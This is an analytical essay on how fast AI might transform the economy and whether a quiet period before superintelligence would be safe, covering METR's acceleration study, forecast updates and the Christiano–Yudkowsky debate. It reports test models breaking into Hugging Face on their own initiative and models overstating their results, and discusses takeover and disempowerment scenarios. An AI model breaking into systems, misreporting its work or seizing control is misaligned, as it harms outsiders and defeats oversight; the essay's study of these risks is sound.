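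In this story, superintelligence comes five months after AGI is publicly announced. Altman's quiet couple of years would shrink to a few months, and growth figures might barely show the change in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers, have disagreed about whether growth figures would show it.

### Automating ordinary work

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI set out the economic argument for abrupt change, which does not depend on a secret laboratory. They asked whether AI could produce explosive growth, meaning world output growing by about 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate.

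Today, a country that gets richer can build more factories, but it can't quickly add workers. As machines multiply, there are fewer people to run each one, so each new machine adds less output. If AI can do the work, investment can add workers too. Suppose the equipment for one AI worker costs $100,000, and the worker produces $60,000 a year after running costs. If the owners spend half of that on more AI workers, the AI workforce grows by 30% a year. Some of the new workers would do research, which would make all of them more productive and raise growth further.

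The argument holds only if AI can substitute for people across almost the whole economy, including physical work. Otherwise, Cowen's slow sectors would limit overall growth. But the economy may be able to grow a lot before it reaches that limit. If AI did nine tenths of all work and people moved to the remaining tenth, output could rise tenfold even if the economy needed the two kinds of work in fixed proportions. At 30% growth a year, that would take almost nine years. Energy, raw materials and the time it takes to build things could slow growth sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth was plausible, but they were not confident of it.

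In 2025 the two founded Mechanize with Matthew Barnett, another former Epoch researcher, to build training environments for AI that can do people's jobs. The founders expect most of AI's economic value to come from automating ordinary work, and relatively little from automating research.

Erdil is nonetheless sceptical that this will happen soon. In Patel's November 2026 debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. He has argued that past progress came largely from more computing power and data, and that AI still lacks several abilities that more thinking in a laboratory will not supply. On this view, growth could eventually be explosive, but people would first see automation spread through the economy for years.

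### Amodei's limits on speed

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believes in the loop but expects the outside world to slow its effects. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and described what would still constrain it. Experiments take time because cells and animals grow at their own pace. Data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and physical laws set limits. People also have to follow laws, run clinical trials and change their habits.

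Amodei thought AI would gradually get around many of these limits, though never all of them. He expected it to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual speed. That is far slower than a sudden singularity, but still much faster than the couple of decades Narayanan estimated for the economic transformation.

His 2026 statements put more weight on speed. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors by itself. In February, he told Patel that AI would spread through the economy much faster than earlier technologies, but not instantly. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes his September appeal to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier,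 Part 2*, he wanted legislation that might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

### Is AI research speeding up?

The best evidence on the loop comes from a study of Amodei's company, Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

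METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. It relied partly on an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

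The figure depends on how it is calculated. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR suggested that it may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

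Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. That motive is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, especially for the 80%. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. The company's published figures don't help much either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

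Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models are consistent with one jump and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The case for sustained acceleration depends on models the company had not released.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the overall pace of progress would be a larger change than it sounds. Part of the progress comes from extra computing power, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast for the total to double. If experiments and researchers matter about equally, the researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, raises this to perhaps ten times, because ideas get harder to find as progress speeds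 up. The same arithmetic implies strong limits on acceleration, since making researchers ten times faster would only double the pace of progress.

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless much changed within weeks or he was using the term loosely.

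In the same month as DeepMind's report, Epoch AI directly tested whether AI models can invent, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

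Epoch's result is compatible with METR's. AI can save researchers a great deal of time on coding and experiments while people still supply the best ideas, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Progress can also accelerate without any feedback loop, when researchers find a new method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

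### The AI Futures Project changes its forecast

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, later checked its forecasts against events. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. If progress continued at that pace, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, while coding scores and the speed-up from AI assistance were behind. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

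The authors later raised the 65% to about 75%. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70–90%. Their median dates for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues then changed their minds because of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculated on 10 November that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have, which put the world five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They defined this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also gave a 35–65%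 chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They accept that the model was wrong but have not determined where the error lies. A version that keeps only the simulations matching METR's estimate gives a median arrival date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Simpler extrapolations, some of which assume no further acceleration, mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, so the new forecast does not depend on the faulty model alone.

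The forecast rests heavily on METR's figure for Anthropic. If the true acceleration were closer to 1.4 times, and AI still accounted for 80% of it, AI's contribution would fall from 1.7 times to about 1.3. That is roughly the top of the range that, according to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026. The lower figure would remove much of the reason for the sudden change. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, as Amodei is now asking companies to do.

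## Whether a quiet period would be a safe one

Altman said in 2024 that many safety concerns would not arrive with AGI. His forecast that society would change little does not imply this, because it could mean that economic output keeps growing at its usual rate, that most people's daily lives stay much the same, or that the same people and institutions remain in control of events.

Any of these can change without the others. Social media altered how people spend their evenings, but most of it is free and adds little to measured output. From 1790 to 1840, British output per head grew rapidly while working-class wages stagnated. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert raises this episode, called Engels' pause, as a possible precedent for AI in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026). After a coup, a country can have a new ruler while shops open as usual the next morning. Altman was talking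 mainly about the economy and daily life, but whether a quiet period is safe depends mainly on control.

### Would economic growth give a warning?

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. AI Impacts, a research group, treats this as a definition of slow takeoff. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be one of the most dramatic periods in economic history. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At the recent rate of about 3%, doubling takes more than 23 years.

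He reasons that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already extremely useful. If he is right, a quiet economy is fairly reassuring, because economic growth would visibly rise some years before superintelligence arrived.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks growth figures might not change before a catastrophe. In his exchange with Christiano (2021), he said he expected growth to continue at about 5% a year until everybody "falls over dead in 3 seconds". He argued that regulation and inertia already hold the economy back more than a shortage of good ideas does. For example, scientists could design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it took far longer, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. A company might have the technology for a true self-driving car and still be waiting for approval when the world ended.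 He thought AI's economic effect would stay small until a system was capable enough to get around the bureaucracy and act without anyone's permission.

Yudkowsky also argued that a slightly worse system can have a much smaller effect. Whether a nuclear chain reaction grows or dies out depends on how many further reactions each one sets off on average. Over 10,000 rounds, a reaction with an average of 0.999 shrinks about 22,000-fold, while one with an average of 1.001 grows by about the same factor. He thought AI that improves itself could have a similar threshold. His other main example was chimpanzees, which have most of the brain machinery that humans have but don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

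Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies try to make every version of their AI as useful as they can. If one system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, so the explosion would have started with the earlier system. He also doubted that bureaucracy could hold back the whole world. Some places would refuse to build, but AI could still improve factories, robots, solar panels and semiconductors elsewhere.

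They also disagreed about warnings. Christiano expected that the world would be visibly strange, and people probably frightened, before the most powerful systems arrived. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, when regulators moved as slowly as usual despite the emergency. Warnings seem to me the weaker part of Christiano's case for feeling safe, because they help only if governments act on them.

Coding assistants have gradually become useful, much as Christiano predicted in 2021, while the wider economy has changed as little as Yudkowsky expected. Neither observation does much to settle their disagreement, because Christiano never expected growth to take off while AI was weak, and Yudkowsky did not rule out gradual improvement in tools. Christiano suggested betting on whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before a catastrophe. Yudkowsky worried that a rebound from the pandemic might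 reach that figure by accident, and Christiano noted that Yudkowsky could not win the bet until the catastrophe happened.

### How late the warning could come

Even smooth progress can leave growth figures looking ordinary until late. Christiano illustrated this in a comment on *a slow takeoff might still look fast*. Suppose AI can do anything people can, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles in a single year when AI goes from producing as much as people do to producing three times as much. The table covers the years before that, both for this case and for AI output that grows fivefold a year, with human output held constant.

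| Year | Growth in total output if AI output triples yearly | If AI output grows fivefold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Four years before the doubling year | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Three years before | 7% | 1% |
| Two years before | 20% | 5% |
| One year before | 50% | 25% |
| Doubling year | 100% | 100% |

In the first case, output grows by 98% over the four years before the doubling year. Ordinary growth in human output would push that past a doubling, so Christiano's prediction narrowly holds. In the second case, output grows by only a third over the four years, and GDP would show little unusual until about two years before it doubled.

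The model is crude because people and AI working together usually produce more than the sum of what each could do alone, which would spread the growth over more years. But it still led Christiano to raise his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, meaning that the one-year doubling comes first, from 30% to 40–50%. Most of that probability was in scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow takeoff. He put the chance of the more abrupt jumps that Yudkowsky had in mind below 10%.

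### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

The two did manage to agree on one clear-cut bet. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote that he gave less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky more than 16%, that an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet.

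Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano did. By Bayes' rule, someone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after it happened. Christiano at first endorsed this update, then softened it because neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

He had also written in advance that losing would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, or by less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems. But he thought a loss would be little evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields where many companies compete, because few people had been investing in theorem proving. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. So the result is some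 evidence for Yudkowsky's general view that AI surprises people, but poor evidence about what the economy will look like before AGI.

### Control can change before output does

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that both sides were paying too much attention to GDP. The point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, is what matters for safety. Better AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but they might require different abilities and each would follow after its own delay, so there is no particular reason to expect them at the same time. AI has to spread through thousands of industries to raise world output, but it only has to neutralise its opponents to take control.

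His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and it would have been very hard for anyone else to reverse this. But growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850, so an economist looking only at world output would have missed one of the largest transfers of power in history.

The example shows that power can shift before growth accelerates, but not that it usually does. Conquest takes territory and wealth from other people, so it need not increase the world's total wealth. Kokotajlo granted that the point of no return might come years after growth accelerates. After discussing it with him, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, because companies can put new AI products to use much faster than they could earlier technologies. But Kokotajlo only needs to show that normal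 growth is poor evidence of safety, and I think he has done so.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose control without any sudden jump in AI's abilities and without any AI trying to seize power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. Firms need workers, whose wages make them customers that other firms want to please. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them reasons to educate their citizens and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, and they might refuse.

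AI could end employers' and governments' need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved into other work, but AI that could do nearly all cognitive work would leave them far fewer jobs to move into. A government would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted if it got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies, and less reason to fear them if its police were automated.

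*Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use and draws a comparison with states that live on oil revenue, claiming that most of their citizens are very poor. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, two of its examples, where oil money pays for a fairly comfortable life. Those countries illustrate the worry better than poor ones would, because their citizens have had rising living standards and little say in government.

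The third part of the argument is that people might not stop the process because each step would look sensible at the time. A company that let AI choose its suppliers would beat one that needed a manager to approve every decision, and politicians would take advice from whichever source was best. Companies that profited from replacing people could spend the profits on influencing politics and public opinion, which would make replacement easier still. Meanwhile the economy might boom. In a simplified model in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Workers in that model would have good reason to feel reassured during the early years, when changing course would be easiest.

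People might end up rich but without influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worse case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses would outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

Tom Davidson disputes that last claim in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own companies, land and shares, and a faithful AI could invest for them. If AI systems earned money, governments could tax it. Davidson finds it hard to see how the presidents of powerful countries and the heads of AI companies would lose control when they had truthful, superhuman advisers to warn them and were few enough to reach an agreement. He accepts that power could become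 extremely concentrated, but he guesses that everyone losing power while AI remains obedient is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by disobedient AI. He adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

Kulveit replied that someone can have formal control without real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say over how the government spends it. Similarly, AI systems working for a government or a large company might serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge, who would become a figurehead. Property offers less protection than it seems to, because owners depend on the state to enforce their rights, and someone with no wages would lose everything if the state stopped.

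The monarchy is an awkward example for him because, as another commenter pointed out, Parliament's supporters beheaded one English king and drove out another, so the kings did not just gradually become irrelevant. Elites who saw their power slipping might also fight to keep it.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a more formal reply to the idea that laws will protect people. It treats people and AI as two parties to a bargain. The AI has a reason to respect property and contracts only as long as its dependence on people, plus what it would lose in a conflict, is greater than the share of resources that people need. That dependence falls towards zero as AI learns to do without human work. This is a serious problem if AI wants things for itself, but Davidson assumed AI that wants what its owners want, so the argument doesn't answer the core of his objection.

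I think Davidson is right that some people would probably keep their power. That is little comfort to most people, who own little and depend on wages. On either view, the majority could lose its influence during years of good growth and falling prices. Davidson's point about having time to respond would then hold only if people noticed while they still had some leverage.

### What people notice

In July 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models under test had broken into another company, Hugging Face, on their own initiative. The disclosure came seven months after Altman said that AGI had gone whooshing by, and about six weeks before Brockman welcomed the AGI era. Whichever date is used for AGI's arrival, a real safety failure happened at around the same time, well before anyone claimed to have superintelligence. The models acted against an outsider's interests without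 being told to, which is an early form of the problem that worries Yudkowsky, and they did so while most people's lives carried on as usual. Altman could fairly answer that one break-in is far less serious than the disasters OpenAI was founded to prevent.

The American public is uneasy about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts. Only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over that period, compared with 56% of the experts. Most of this unease cannot come from people having lost work to AI themselves, because AI has had little effect on employment outside a few groups of young workers.

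Lambert tries to explain why most people have noticed so little change from AI. Earlier industrial revolutions gave households things they could touch, such as cheaper clothes, sewing machines, indoor plumbing and better lamps. AI has mostly given them better search and amusing pictures, and its largest benefits may reach them indirectly. For example, a patient whose doctor prescribes a new miracle cure probably won't thank an AI company for it. Lambert thinks AI already is, or soon will be, as fundamental as electricity to office work, which he estimates is about half of the American economy. People in the other half see technology companies booming while their own lives stay the same, and he worries that their resentment could stall AI much as public opposition stalled nuclear power.

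Lambert expects much slower change than Patel, who expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Lambert thinks the average American's home, relationships and daily routine could look very similar in 50 years. That may be right, but daily life could look similar whether people or AIs are making the decisions.

He wrote the essay in September 2026, after a few weeks away for his wedding in New England. During that time he used AI only to search and to make the seating chart. Many of the people he met brought up the Hugging Face break-in but did not know what it meant.
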